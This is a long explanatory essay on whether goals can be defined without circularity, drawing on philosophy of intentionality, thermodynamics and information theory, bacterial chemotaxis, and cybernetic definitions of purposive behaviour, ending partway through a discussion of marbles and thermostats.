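# Defining goals without circularity: intentionality, goal-directedness and physics

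## What are a goal, intentionality and entropy?

A goal is the end state or outcome towards which a system's behaviour is directed. People have goals, and biologists often write as though bacteria, embryos and migrating birds had them too. Explaining what "directed" means is much harder. The usual definition of a goal, as an outcome an agent desires, is circular because a desire is already a state directed at an outcome. Philosophers and scientists have therefore tried to define goals through behaviour, natural selection, information or the flow of energy. A successful definition would use no mental or purposive terms, allow for goals that a system fails to reach, leave some things without goals, and determine which goal a system has. Whether it must also be independent of who is describing the system is disputed.

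These attempts borrow from the philosophy of mind and from thermodynamics, and few readers know both.

### Goals, functions, intentionality and intentions

Ava is looking for her keys, a thermostat is keeping her flat near 20 °C, and a bacterium is swimming up a sugar gradient. Ordinary speech describes all three as trying to do something, and so fails to distinguish between having a goal, having a function, having a state that is about something, and intending to act.

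A function is what a thing is for. Okasha (2022) argues in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for but not what their goal is, because antlers are structures and only activities, processes and whole organisms can have goals. Ava's keys likewise have a function, which is to open her door, but no goal.

Some behaviours have both a goal and a function, and the two need not match. Okasha discusses freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water each day. The philosopher Larry Wright argued in 1973 that the movement's goal is to keep the light around the animals roughly constant, which experimenters can check with lamps, while its function is to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha thinks Wright had the biology slightly wrong and that the benefit is more likely something such as escape from predators, but the goal and function still differ.

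Intentionality is a philosopher's term for being about something or directed at something. Ava's belief that her keys are in the kitchen is about the keys and the kitchen. A state's content is what it is about, or what would make it true or satisfied. If the keys are in the car, Ava's belief misrepresents where they are. Having a function is not enough for intentionality. A heart has the function of pumping blood and can fail at it, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* points out, it is not about anything.

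An intention, in the everyday sense, is a state of mind that leads to action, such as Ava's intention to search the kitchen. Her beliefs, hopes and fears also have intentionality, but they are not intentions. The two words look alike only because both come from a Latin verb for stretching or aiming.

A thermostat also separates these ideas. In an old wall model, a strip of two bonded metals bends as the room cools until it closes an electrical contact and starts the boiler. As the room warms, the strip bends back and the boiler stops. The thermostat's makers gave it a function, but it intends nothing. It returns the room to the same temperature after an open window or a cold night, which is why many writers credit it with a goal. Writers disagree about whether the curve of the strip is *about* the temperature.

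The bacterium is the hardest case, and biologists know in some detail how it works. *Escherichia coli* swims in straight runs of about a second, broken by tumbles of about a tenth of a second that point it in a random direction, according to *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* (chemotaxis is movement guided by chemicals). Molecules of an attractant, such as galactose, bind to receptors on the cell. Binding lowers the activity of an enzyme whose product triggers tumbling, so the cell runs for longer. A slower chemical change in the receptors then cancels the effect. Hazelbauer (2012), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, puts the lag between the fast change and the slow one at about four seconds. This lag serves as a memory, so the cell in effect compares the current concentration with that of a few seconds ago. Runs up the gradient last longer than runs down it,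 so on average the cell moves toward higher concentrations.

Biophysicists openly describe bacterial chemotaxis as having a goal. *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (2024) gives the system's goal as moving up a chemical gradient rather than estimating the concentration. The function of this movement is probably feeding. The review *Multiple functions of flagellar motility and chemotaxis in bacterial physiology* cites several studies in which the strongest attractants were also the bacteria's preferred nutrients.

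However, the chemicals that attract *E. coli* only loosely match the ones that feed it. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler showed that the bacteria also swim towards close chemical relatives of galactose that they cannot metabolise. According to Hazelbauer, Adler concluded that the cell responds to the molecule itself, regardless of any benefit to the cell. *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* also cites Adler's finding that some chemicals the bacteria metabolise extensively fail to attract them. A cell that climbs a gradient of a sugar it cannot metabolise reaches the highest concentration but gets no food from it. Whether it succeeded depends on whether its goal was the high concentration or food, and its path through the water is the same either way.

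None of this requires crediting the bacterium with an intention. According to Okasha, the biologist Ernst Mayr counted its movement as goal-directed but reserved the word "purposive" for animals that have a mental representation of the goal and act to attain it.

### Two marks of intentionality

The modern discussion of intentionality begins with Franz Brentano, a philosopher and psychologist who proposed in 1874 that it sets minds apart from everything physical. He was struck that this relation can hold even when one of its terms doesn't exist. Most relations need both terms. If Cleopatra kissed Caesar, there was a Caesar for her to kiss. But "Ponce de Leon searched for the fountain of youth", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, can be true although there was no fountain. Similarly, Ava can go on looking for her keys after a rubbish lorry has crushed them, though she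 can no longer trip over them.

So one mark of intentionality is that its object need not exist. The other is that replacing one correct name or description of the object with another can turn a true report into a false one. Oedipus stood next to Jocasta, and Jocasta was his mother, so he stood next to his mother, whether he knew it or not. But although he wanted to marry Jocasta, it does not follow that he wanted to marry his mother. The encyclopedia's example is Venus, which is also called Hesperus and Phosphorus. Someone who does not know that these are the same planet can believe that Hesperus is shining without believing that Phosphorus is. This suggests that a full report of someone's goal has to describe its object in the right way.

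In 1957 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm built these marks into a working criterion for sentences about the mind. He added the condition that neither the report of an attitude nor its denial should imply that the thing believed or hoped is true. The marks are useful signs of intentionality but a poor definition of it. "Tom knows that Cicero denounced Catiline" implies that Cicero denounced Catiline, so it fails the added condition, but it would be strange to conclude that knowledge is not about anything. Statements of natural law raise the opposite problem, because they can show one of the marks even though no mind is involved. It may be a law that all Ps are Q, and every Q may happen to be R, without its being a law that all Ps are R, so replacing "Q" with "R" can make a true statement of law false.

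### Entropy, equilibrium and free energy

Entropy measures how widely probability spreads over the states a system might be in. Say that Ava's keys are in one of eight drawers and each drawer is equally likely. She can find them with three yes-or-no questions, each of which halves the number of drawers left, and the entropy is 3 bits. The general formula is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of state i. Eight probabilities of 1/8 give exactly 3. If the keys are in the top drawer half the time, and the other seven drawers share the remaining half equally, the entropy drops to about 2.4 bits. If Ava knows the drawer, it is zero.

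In thermodynamics, the states are the microscopic arrangements of a system's molecules, and physicists usually measure entropy in joules per kelvin. One bit equals k_B ln 2, or about 9.6 × 10⁻²⁴ joules per kelvin, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. The entropy of ordinary objects is therefore very large in bits. For example, melting one gram of ice raises its entropy by roughly 10²³ bits.

By the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of a system and its surroundings does not fall, apart from tiny fluctuations. When a cup of coffee at 80 °C passes 100 joules of heat to a room at 20 °C, the coffee loses about 0.28 joules per kelvin of entropy and the room gains about 0.34. The difference, about 0.06, is new entropy. A process's entropy production is the rate at which it creates new entropy. The second law allows a system's entropy to fall, as the coffee's does, as long as its surroundings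 gain at least as much, and both refrigerators and growing bacteria work this way.

Once the coffee has cooled to 20 °C, its molecules still move, but nothing changes on the large scale and there is no net flow of matter or energy. This condition is called equilibrium. A system can be steady without being at equilibrium. In January, Ava's flat stays at 20 °C because the radiators supply heat as fast as the windows lose it, but the flat is far from equilibrium with the street. A living cell is also far from equilibrium, since it takes in food and gives off heat and waste, and a bacterium that reaches equilibrium with its surroundings is dead.

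Thermodynamic free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do work. For a system that exchanges heat with surroundings at a constant temperature T, it is

F = U − TS

where U is the system's energy and S its entropy in joules per kelvin. The most work the system can do equals the fall in F. Compressed air at room temperature has almost the same energy as the same air let loose in the room, yet only the compressed air will drive a drill. What it has is lower entropy, and so more free energy. At equilibrium F is as low as it can go and no work remains to be had. (A quantity from statistics, variational free energy, shares the name and some of the algebra. It bounds how improbable an observation is under a model, and nobody can run a drill on it.)

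### Mutual information and the cost of erasing a bit

A bacterium can climb a gradient only if something inside it varies with the concentration outside. Mutual information measures that kind of dependence, as the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ] = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. Take a simplified cell for which the concentration is equally likely to be rising or falling, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. Its sensor has two states and is right nine times out of ten. An observer who reads the sensor still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. A sensor that is right half the time carries no information, but one that is always wrong carries the full bit, because an observer can reverse its readings. Mutual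 information depends on how reliably two things vary together, not on whether the readings are correct.

Real cells manage with far less information. In *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021) tracked swimming bacteria and separately measured the activity of the signalling enzyme in hundreds of cells held in place. The attractant was a relative of the amino acid aspartate, not a sugar. In shallow gradients, the cells acquired about a hundredth of a bit per second, compared with the roughly one bit per second needed to tell up from down before each tumble. They still climbed the gradient at about two-thirds of the maximum speed possible at that information rate.

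Mattingly and colleagues made this measurement with transfer entropy, a quantity related to mutual information that they could split by direction. This let them count only the influence of the signal on the behaviour. Plain mutual information was unsuitable because a bacterium's own swimming produces the changes in concentration that it meets, so even the movements of a cell with no senses would share information with those changes.

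In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least k_B T ln 2 of heat into surroundings at temperature T, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin. A memory that is equally likely to hold 0 or 1 has an entropy of k_B ln 2. Resetting it to 1, whatever it held before, reduces that entropy to zero. By the second law of thermodynamics, the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy as the memory lost, which requires at least k_B T ln 2 of heat.

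In *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics* (2012), Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues tested this with a glass bead two micrometres across. A laser that switched rapidly between two points held the bead in one of two wells, which stood for 0 and 1. To erase the memory, they lowered the barrier between the wells, pushed the bead towards the well for 1, and raised the barrier again. The mean heat, typically taken over more than 600 cycles, came closer to Landauer's figure as the cycles were made slower. The mean did not fall below that figure, although single cycles sometimes did.

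An unreliable erasure requires less work. Bérut and colleagues give a general bound for a reset that succeeds only some of the time. At a 90% success rate, the bound is 0.53 of k_B T ln 2, the same fraction as in the sensor example and by the same arithmetic. The principle has had persistent critics, and the figure of k_B T ln 2 assumes a memory whose two states are physically alike. Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2016), in *Erasure without Work in an Asymmetric Double-Well Potential*, built a memory with unequal wells and erased it with less than k_B T ln 2 of work on average.

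### Why physics looks like an unpromising place to find goals

None of these quantities is a goal or specifies one. The basic laws of physics relate a system's state at one time to its state at another, without marking any state as the one to be reached. For example, Newton's laws can be used to calculate the planets' positions next year, or last year, from their positions and velocities today and the forces between them.

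A marble released on the inside of a bowl always ends up at the bottom, and an onlooker could call the bottom its goal. But the equations for its motion contain only gravity, friction and the shape of the bowl. The bottom is just where the forces balance, and if somebody drills a hole in the side, the marble drops through it. Equilibrium is similar. The second law of thermodynamics gives change a direction, and a hot cup of coffee cools toward room temperature, but it has not failed at anything while it is still hot.

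Physicists can also write mechanics in a form that looks more purposeful. Principles of least action pick out a particle's path between a given start and end, as if the particle had a destination. In ordinary mechanics, though, these principles are equivalent to equations of motion that work forward from the particle's initial state alone, and the "destination" is whatever point on the path the physicist chose as the end for the calculation.

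Brentano's puzzle makes goals even harder to explain physically. Forces act between things that exist, so a goal that nobody has reached yet, or that nobody could ever reach, cannot exert one. The fountain of youth, for example, exerted no force on Ponce de Leon's ships. Whatever steered him was already present in him and his surroundings while he searched, so a physical account of his goal has to find the fountain's role there.

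## Why is it circular to define a goal as a desired outcome?

Ponce de Leon's desire for the fountain of youth is the obvious candidate for what steered him. The desire existed while he searched, even though the fountain did not, and it helps to explain where he sailed. But defining a goal as an outcome that an agent desires doesn't explain what makes his desire a desire for the fountain.

### The circle

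In *Where do goals come from?*, Rolf and Asada (2014) explore how a robot that starts with no goals could acquire some. They define a goal as a set of world states that an agent, in a certain situation, "desires to achieve" through its own action. It is a set because many details do not matter. If Ava's goal is to have her keys in her hand, any state in which she is holding them will do, whatever the temperature of the room. Getting as much reward as possible does not count as a goal, because there is no particular state at which the agent would be done. A sunny day does not count either, because Ava can do nothing to bring one about. Ava could stand on a chair, but that is a goal only if she wants to do it. Rolf and Asada call this desire the "constituting aspect" of goals.

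Defining a goal as a desired outcome is circular because explaining what a desire is requires the notion of a goal. When Ava searches the kitchen for her keys, having them is her goal, on this definition, because she desires it. Her search may also leave the kitchen tidy, but her desire is directed at having the keys because that is what would satisfy it. A knock on the head might also end the desire, but without satisfying it. An outcome satisfies a desire, rather than merely ending it, only if the desire was for that outcome, and what a desire is for is its goal.

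Defining a goal with related words, such as "preference", "trying", "success" or "agent", brings back the same assumption. A preference is an attitude towards outcomes that may never happen, so it is already directed at something. Defining preference by choice, as an economist might, doesn't avoid the problem. If Ava spoons salt into her tea, thinking it is sugar, she has chosen the salt without preferring salty tea, and explaining why requires mentioning what she thought. Trying to find the keys means doing things in order to find them, and the search succeeds if it reaches its goal. The assumption is harder to see in "agent". Defining an agent as something that acts for the sake of ends already assumes goals. If any system counts as an agent, then a definition of goals as what an agent desires relies on the word "desires" alone to exclude rivers.

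Rolf and Asada do not stop at desire. They treat a goal as a description of something at a lower level, such as a system of rewards, and they show that any reward function can take this form:

r(c, a) = −‖h(c) − f(a)‖² + e_c(c) + e_a(a)

Here c is the situation, h(c) is the goal in that situation, a is the action, f(a) is its outcome and r is the reward. The reward rises as the outcome gets closer to the goal, apart from two correction terms, one for the situation and one for the action. If the reward is a number that an engineer has built into a robot, the formula doesn't refer to any desires.

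However, the formula alone does not settle what the goal is. In one dimension, if the goal and the outcome are both 2, the robot has reached its goal. If we double every goal and halve every outcome, the goal becomes 4 and the outcome 1, which is a miss. But the reward stays the same for every situation and action if we also add 3h(c)² to the situation term and subtract ¾f(a)² from the action term. The rewards alone therefore cannot determine which description is right. And because the result covers any reward function, it cannot distinguish systems that have goals from systems to which somebody has attached a number. These points matter a great deal for explaining what directedness is, but little for Rolf and Asada's purpose, which was to give a learning robot compact descriptions of its task.

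### Brentano, Chisholm and Quine

Brentano claimed in 1874 that only minds have intentionality. If he was right, every definition of directedness has to rely on something mental that is already directed, so he would have expected this circularity.

In *Perceiving*, Chisholm turned this into a claim about vocabulary. He proposed that people can describe everything non-psychological without intentional sentences, but that describing belief and desire requires either intentional sentences or special terms that have no other use. Instead of saying that a cash register "knows" that 7 and 5 are 12, someone can say that it prints 12 when 7 and 5 are pressed. A psychologist could avoid saying that a man takes something to be a deer by calling his perceptual environment "deer-inclusive", but this term has no use except to describe someone who takes something to be a deer.

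Chisholm (1952), in *Intentionality and the Theory of Signs*, had already applied the idea to purposes in nature. He suggested that when we say an acorn's purpose is to grow into an oak, we are really talking about either some agent's purpose or the acorn's dispositions and tendencies. The first reading assumes a mind, while the second gives the acorn no more purpose than a storm that is tending to go out to sea. A non-circular definition of goals therefore has to distinguish goals from mere tendencies without assuming a mind.

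His main argument in 1957 was based on trying to define expectation, which he thought was one of the simplest intentional states. Suppose that to expect an event is to be in a bodily state that the event would fulfil, or that its absence would disrupt. "Fulfil" and "disrupt" would refer to measurable physiological effects, such as reinforcement and shock. Now suppose Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railway station within 25 minutes. His state is not fulfilled if he meets her but takes her for someone else, yet it is fulfilled if he meets a stranger and takes her for his aunt. If he meets his aunt at the station while believing that he is at the bus terminal, he may be surprised even though what he expected has happened.

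The definition can cover these cases if we add that Jones recognises his aunt, knows where he is and is looking for her. But "recognises", "knows" and "is looking for" are the kind of terms the definition was supposed to replace.

This does not prove that every definition must fail, and Chisholm did not claim it did. He allowed that physiologists might one day describe a dog's expectation of food without intentional terms, and that somebody might then account for human belief in terms of such simple expectations. Until then, he thought there was some justification for accepting Brentano's thesis. A bacterium is simpler than a dog, so starting with bacteria is consistent with his argument.

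Another possible way out of the circle is to explain thought through language. Chisholm and the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars argued about this in letters published in 1958. According to Tsuchiya, in *Meaning and Intentionality*, both rejected reducing thought to behaviour. Sellars held that people model their concept of a thought on speech, although he accepted that thoughts cause meaningful speech. Chisholm replied that words get their meaning from thoughts as the moon gets its light from the sun (Pasanek 2004). He argued that people could still think without noises and marks, though less well, but that noises and marks would mean nothing if there were no living things. He also thought it dogmatic to deny that infants and animals have desires before they have language. If he was right, language is a poor way to break the circle, because its directedness comes from its users' minds.

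In 1960 the American philosopher W. V. Quine agreed with Chisholm that intentional terms cannot be explained in non-intentional terms. He pointed out that one could conclude from this that people cannot do without intentional terms and need a separate science for them, but he concluded instead that the terms have no scientific basis and a science of them would be empty.

Quine compared describing a creature's wishes and strivings to acting a part. When Ava says that a mouse wants the cheese, she imagines herself in the mouse's place and says what seems natural from there. How much of herself she should carry over depends on why she is describing the mouse, and Quine thought there was often no fact about whether such a description was true. He accepted such talk in daily life but wanted to leave it out of any account of what the world is ultimately like. *Three Contrasts in Quine on Modality*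 objects that his treatment of belief and searching in *Word and Object* gives up too much, since a science of these states need not accept Brentano's account of them. Both of Quine's conclusions also assume that no reduction will succeed, so a successful one would undermine them.

### When a circle is harmless

Dictionaries contain many circular definitions and still work well. Someone who knows what an aim is can learn the word "goal" from an entry that defines it as an aim, even if the dictionary also defines an aim as a goal.

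Circular definitions can determine what their terms refer to if together they contain enough independent information. For example, x + y = 10 and x − y = 2 each define x only in terms of y, but together they give x = 6 and y = 4. If the second equation were 2x + 2y = 20, it would add no information, and x could be any number.

Two concepts can also be defined in terms of each other without the things they describe depending on each other. The philosopher Mark Okrent, who defends the Aristotelian view of goals, draws this distinction in *Teleology, Intentionality and Acting for Reasons*. Suppose "pleasant" means "such as would cause pleasure in creatures like us". Nobody could understand the word without understanding pleasure, but a warm evening could still be pleasant in this sense if no such creatures existed. Similarly, goals might exist where there are no desires, even if nobody could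 grasp the concept of a goal without the concept of a desire.

The circle does defeat an explanation if the aim is to say what directedness consists of, because such an explanation has to rest on facts that do not already include directedness. Quine, in *Replies*, recalls a definition of sameness of meaning that worked only in a language with a suitable word for "necessarily". To know which sentences the word applied to, one already had to understand a closely related notion of meaning. He called this "not flatly circular, but something like it". The same fault appears when goals are defined by desires, desires by satisfaction, and satisfaction by what a desire is for.

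### Ways out of the circle

One reply is to accept directedness as basic. In a later essay, *The Primacy of the Intentional*, Chisholm holds that the German word "Pferd" is about horses because people use it to express thoughts about horses. He does not try to derive the thoughts' directedness from the word. Every theory takes something as basic, and physicists do not define electric charge in simpler terms either. But they have exact laws for charge, such as the law for the force between two charges at a given distance, and nobody has comparable laws for directedness. The reply also leaves it unclear whether the bacterium has this basic property or only appears to have a goal.

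Another reply defines belief and desire together by their causes and effects. The American philosopher David Lewis set out the method around 1970, building on the work of the British philosopher Frank Ramsey. Suppose Ava has two internal states, x and y. Light from keys on a table causes x, being locked out causes y, and the two together make her hand move to the table. Her belief is whatever state has x's causes and effects, and her desire is whatever state has y's. The definition doesn't use the words "belief" or "desire", and the two states depend on each other as the two unknowns in the equations do.

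For this to work, the theory must describe Ava's behaviour as her hand moving, not as her reaching for her keys, because reaching for something is already goal-directed. Okrent sees this as the main difference between the usual causal theories, which are meant to explain behaviour described without goals, and the Aristotelian view, which starts with behaviour already described in terms of goals, such as a lion hunting or hiding.

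A bigger difficulty is that the same causes and effects may fit more than one pair of desire and belief. Suppose Ava walks to the kitchen. She may want her keys and believe they are there, or want tea and believe it is there. If she then leaves with the keys and no tea, we can still keep the second explanation by adding a few beliefs, such as that the tea had run out and that she might as well pick up the keys. Fuller theories rule out many such pairs, but it is an open question whether they leave only one.

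Success semantics tries to derive a belief's content from whether actions succeed. In 1927 Ramsey suggested that a chicken's belief that a kind of caterpillar is poisonous might amount to its avoiding those caterpillars because of unpleasant experiences with them. More generally, a belief's content is the condition that has to hold for the actions it produces to be useful. In Jamie Whyte's 1990 version, a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that actions based on it will fulfil the desire it combines with, whichever desire that is. If Ava wants her keys, her belief that they are in the kitchen makes her search there. If she wants to keep them from her brother, the same belief makes her lock the kitchen door. The success of both actions depends on the keys being in the kitchen, so that is what she believes.

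Chisholm had criticised a similar definition by the British philosopher R. B. Braithwaite. Some people who went over Niagara Falls wanted to survive and believed, correctly, that the water at the bottom was deep, but their actions did not tend to keep them alive. A defender of the definition can reply that their other beliefs must also be true, including any about the strength of their barrel.

This reply does not remove the circularity, because beliefs get their content from the fulfilment of desires. If a desire's content were in turn the outcome it would produce when combined with true beliefs, the content of each would depend on the content of the other. Success semantics therefore has to define the content of desires without appealing to true beliefs. Bertrand Russell proposed in 1921 that a desire's object is, roughly, whatever ends the behaviour that the desire causes. Ludwig Wittgenstein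 objected that if he wanted an apple and someone punched him in the stomach, taking away his appetite, then on this theory he had wanted the punch.

Whyte answered in 1991 that fulfilling a desire also has a rewarding effect. In normal conditions, it makes a creature more likely to repeat what worked. Being punched does not make people seek out more punches. But Jones would find meeting a convincing impostor just as rewarding as meeting his aunt, and a rat finds saccharin rewarding although it contains no nourishment. Whyte therefore needs a definition of "normal" that rules out the impostor and settles whether the rat wants sweetness or food. If "normal" means "usual", then a rat that has only ever tasted saccharin wants saccharin. If it means "working as it should", the definition already assumes a purpose. On teleosemantic theories, natural selection explains what is normal instead.

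The last reply reverses the order of explanation. Okrent compares a lion with an iron bar. The bar responds to water vapour by rusting, more reliably than the lion responds to a buffalo. But the lion's responses help it catch buffalo, while rusting doesn't help the bar do anything. On this view, perception is responding to the world in ways that serve a goal, so it cannot be what gives a creature goals.

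Okrent concludes that there are "no desires without natural ends". On his account, plants and wasps act for ends without having beliefs or desires. An animal has beliefs and desires only if it adapts flexibly to new conditions and corrects its mistakes. A lion's desire, for example, explains why it sometimes hunts the buffalo and sometimes ignores them.

Bogdan (1994), in *Grounds for Cognition*, defends a similar order of explanation. Organisms process information because they have to guide themselves to their goals, and they have goals because their genes program them to maintain and replicate themselves. On his account, a robot or a mineral structure would also objectively have goals if it ran suitable "means/ends programs" to maintain and replicate itself.

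This is the most promising way out, because it can explain the bacterium without first explaining belief and desire. However, it works only if the simpler goals have their own definition. "Means" and "ends" are purposive terms, so Bogdan needs to explain what they are in a mineral structure. Okrent requires that most of what an agent does achieves its immediate goals, but nobody can count successes without first knowing the goals. He also rejects the idea that goal-directed acts are those that make the goal more likely, since much of what agents do for an end is counterproductive. His fuller account relates an agent's behaviours to one another and to its environment, and ties goals to what an organism needs to stay alive.

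### Five tests for a definition

If a goal is a desired outcome, then Ponce de Leon can fail to reach his goal, rocks have no goals, and wanting the fountain of youth is different from wanting any other fountain. These results are correct, but they all depend on the notion of desire. A replacement definition has to produce them without assuming desire.

To pass the first test, non-circularity, a definition of a goal must not use mental or purposive terms, even disguised ones. Chisholm warned that "set for", "ready for" and "behave appropriately to" sound like plain descriptions of behaviour but are intentional, since a dog can be ready for food that never comes. "Function", "success" and "normal" need the same scrutiny.

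A system must also be able to miss its goal, which is the failure test. Chisholm uses an early proposal by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap to show how a definition can rule out error. On this proposal, what a German speaker called Karl means by "Hund" is the condition an object must meet for him to be willing to call it a "Hund". If Karl mistakes a fox for a dog, he is willing to call it a "Hund", so the fox meets the condition and he has made no mistake. Going by what Karl usually does would not help if this were the only fox he ever met, because his word "Fuchs" would then not apply to foxes. Similarly, if a goal were whatever state a system ends up in, nothing could ever fail to reach its goal.

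The exclusion test requires a definition to imply that some things have no goals. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed that to take something to be a dog is to be in a bodily state that one is in whenever a dog stimulates one's senses. Chisholm replied that being alive is such a state, so everyone alive would be taking something to be a dog. A definition that gives the marble in the bowl a goal is too broad in the same way. The test allows things without minds to have goals, and it does not settle whether the thermostat has one.

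To pass the determinacy test, a definition must settle which goal a system has. Okrent notes that a lion can want to eat the meat without wanting to eat the poison, even when the meat is the poison. The bacterium that climbs a gradient of a sugar it cannot use raises the same problem, because its goal might be either food or a high concentration of the sugar. A definition may not need to distinguish goals as finely as we distinguish human desires, but it should at least determine whether this bacterium has succeeded.

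The fifth test, observer-independence, requires that a system have its goal whether or not anyone describes it as having one. The American philosopher Robert Brandom thinks that people who explain the behaviour of animals without language supply the reasons themselves, so the animals' intentionality is only derivative. Okrent disagrees. He holds that when his dog drops a chewy toy at his feet and nuzzles him, it wants to play fetch, and that this would be true even if nobody who could say so had ever existed.

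Those who think that goals depend on interpretation reject this test. Daniel Dennett, for example, holds that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in a way that an observer can reliably predict by attributing them. On this view, a definition of a goal can mention an observer, but it still has to explain the observer's own goals without circularity.

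## Can a goal be defined by behaviour alone?

A definition based on behaviour would not need a theory of desire. If having a goal depends only on how a thing moves and corrects itself, an observer could find the bacterium's goal by watching it, and could do the same for Ava, the thermostat and a guided weapon. The best-known attempt at such a definition comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals.

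### Feedback from the goal

Cybernetics grew out of a wartime project. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow were trying to build a predictor for anti-aircraft guns. Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the predictor had to forecast where an aircraft would be when the shell arrived. Wiener and Bigelow then joined the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth to define purpose for both machines and organisms.

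Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, consider only a thing's input and output, not its internal structure. They call behaviour active if the thing itself supplies the energy for its output. Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the thing reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. Purposeful behaviour is teleological if it is controlled by negative feedback, which means that the difference between the thing's present state and the final one determines what it does next.

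One of their examples is a torpedo that seeks its target. Suppose it picks up the sound of a ship's engines 10 degrees to its left. It turns left by half that angle, listens again, finds an error of 5 degrees, and turns by another 2.5. If the ship changes course, the error grows and the next turn is sharper. Leaving aside the ship's movement and the changing distance, we can write

eₙ₊₁ = (1 − k) eₙ

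where e is the error and k is the size of each turn as a fraction of the error. The error shrinks as long as k is between 0 and 2. If k is 2.5, an error of 10 degrees to the left becomes 15 to the right and then 22.5 to the left, and the torpedo swings ever more widely until it misses.

Rosenblueth and colleagues describe this fault in a machine that steers towards a light. They compare the machine to patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain, whose hands swing more and more as they bring a glass of water to their mouths. In both cases the behaviour has a goal but fails to reach it.

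The definition also excludes clocks, which run in an orderly way but do not move towards a final condition. It excludes guns too. A gun has a use, but hitting a target is not part of how it works, because people can also fire it at random. A snake striking at a frog is a harder case. Rosenblueth and colleagues count the strike as purposeful but not teleological, because it is too fast for the snake to correct and is guided only by signals the frog gave beforehand.

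However, this definition is circular because it defines an error by reference to a goal. It also relies on somebody to interpret the final state as the purpose. An engineer could avoid both problems by saying only that the torpedo's turn depends on the angle between its heading and the direction of the sound, and is zero when that angle is zero. This description uses no purposive terms, but it no longer distinguishes an error from any other quantity that a system happens to reduce.

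### Missing goals and too many goals

In 1950 the American philosopher Richard Taylor objected that the definition covers almost everything, because any active behaviour ends with the behaving object in some definite relation to something else. A clock that runs down just as a train leaves the station, for example, has reached a definite correlation in time with another event. Taylor also pointed out that people look for things that are not there, and an absent object can't send back signals. In his view, having a purpose involves desires and beliefs. Behaviour is only evidence of these, and people can know what they are trying to do without watching themselves.

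Rosenblueth and Wiener replied that purpose is useful to science only if observers can recognise it from the act, without speculating about what is inside the agent. They also did not think that a designer's intentions settle a machine's goal. Tugby notes in *The property of goal-directedness* (2024) that, on their view, a weapon could be directed at killing innocent people even if its designer intended otherwise. Their reply explains why a scientist might want a behavioural definition, but not how an object that isn't there can guide a search.

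Another American philosopher, Israel Scheffler, sharpened the criticism in 1959 by separating two problems. The first is that the goal object may be missing, as in Okasha's example of a salmon swimming home to a stream that has dried up. The second is that the same behaviour can fit several goals. In an example from Scheffler's 1963 book, which Tugby discusses, a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and nothing comes out. The cat may be waiting for a mouse, but its behaviour is equally consistent with waiting for a bird.

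A torpedo that chases a decoy shows two problems with defining a goal by behaviour alone. Until the decoy starts up, the torpedo's path fits both the goal of reaching the ship and the goal of reaching the loudest engine noise. Afterwards it fits only the second. Judged by behaviour alone, a torpedo that hits the decoy has reached its goal, even though the navy that fired it meant it to hit the ship. Methods that fit a utility function to a system's behaviour must also choose whether to treat such a case as success at one goal or failure at another.

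### Plasticity, persistence and independence

Gerd Sommerhoff proposed a definition in 1950 that does not require a signal from the goal. He called it directive correlation. An earlier circumstance affects both the surroundings and the system's response, and the outcome follows only if the response matches the surroundings. In the torpedo's case, the ship's course, c, determines where the ship will be a minute later, e(c). Through the sound of the engines, it also determines how the torpedo steers, r(c). Let m(e) be the steering that leads to a hit when the ship is at e. The steering is directively correlated with the ship's position, with respect to a hit, if

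r(c) = m(e(c)) for every c in some range

and if changing c would change both the ship's position and the steering.

This definition uses no purposive terms, and a lucky hit does not satisfy it. A blindly fired torpedo may match the course the ship took, but it would not have matched other courses the ship might have taken. But the definition does not settle which goal the torpedo has. The same matches between steering and the ship's position lead to a hit, an explosion and the end of the engine noise, so the steering is directively correlated with respect to all three.

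Braithwaite's 1953 version was based on plasticity. He defined the variancy as the collection of all the sets of outside conditions under which a system in a given state would bring about a certain outcome. Behaviour is plastic if the variancy has more than one member. For example, Ava's search is plastic if she would find her keys whether the kitchen door was open or she had to go round by the garden. But observers learn what belongs to the variancy mostly from past successes. According to Tugby, the philosopher Lowell Nissen called such accounts "trial and success" theories and complained that they don't account for goals that a system never reaches.

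The philosopher Ernest Nagel required goal-directed systems to have persistence as well as plasticity. A system is plastic if it can reach an outcome by different paths or from different starting points. It is persistent if, within limits, it compensates for disturbances that would otherwise prevent the outcome. One of his examples is the water content of blood, which stays at about 90% in mammals. If an animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood, and its muscles change how fast they release water into it.

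Nagel's third condition, taken from Sommerhoff, is that the variables governing the system must be independent. Within limits, any value of one must be compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. This condition is meant to exclude processes that simply follow from physical law.

### The marble and the thermostat

Wherever in the bowl Ava pushes the marble, it returns to the bottom, so its behaviour is plastic. It also rolls back if a gust of wind moves it, so its behaviour is persistent. The restoring force increases with the marble's distance from the bottom. For a small displacement x in a round bowl of radius R, the force is about mgx/R, where m is the marble's mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity.

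A thermostat with its boiler also passes both tests. It brings the room to 20 °C whether the room starts at 15 °C or 18 °C, and it compensates for an open window.

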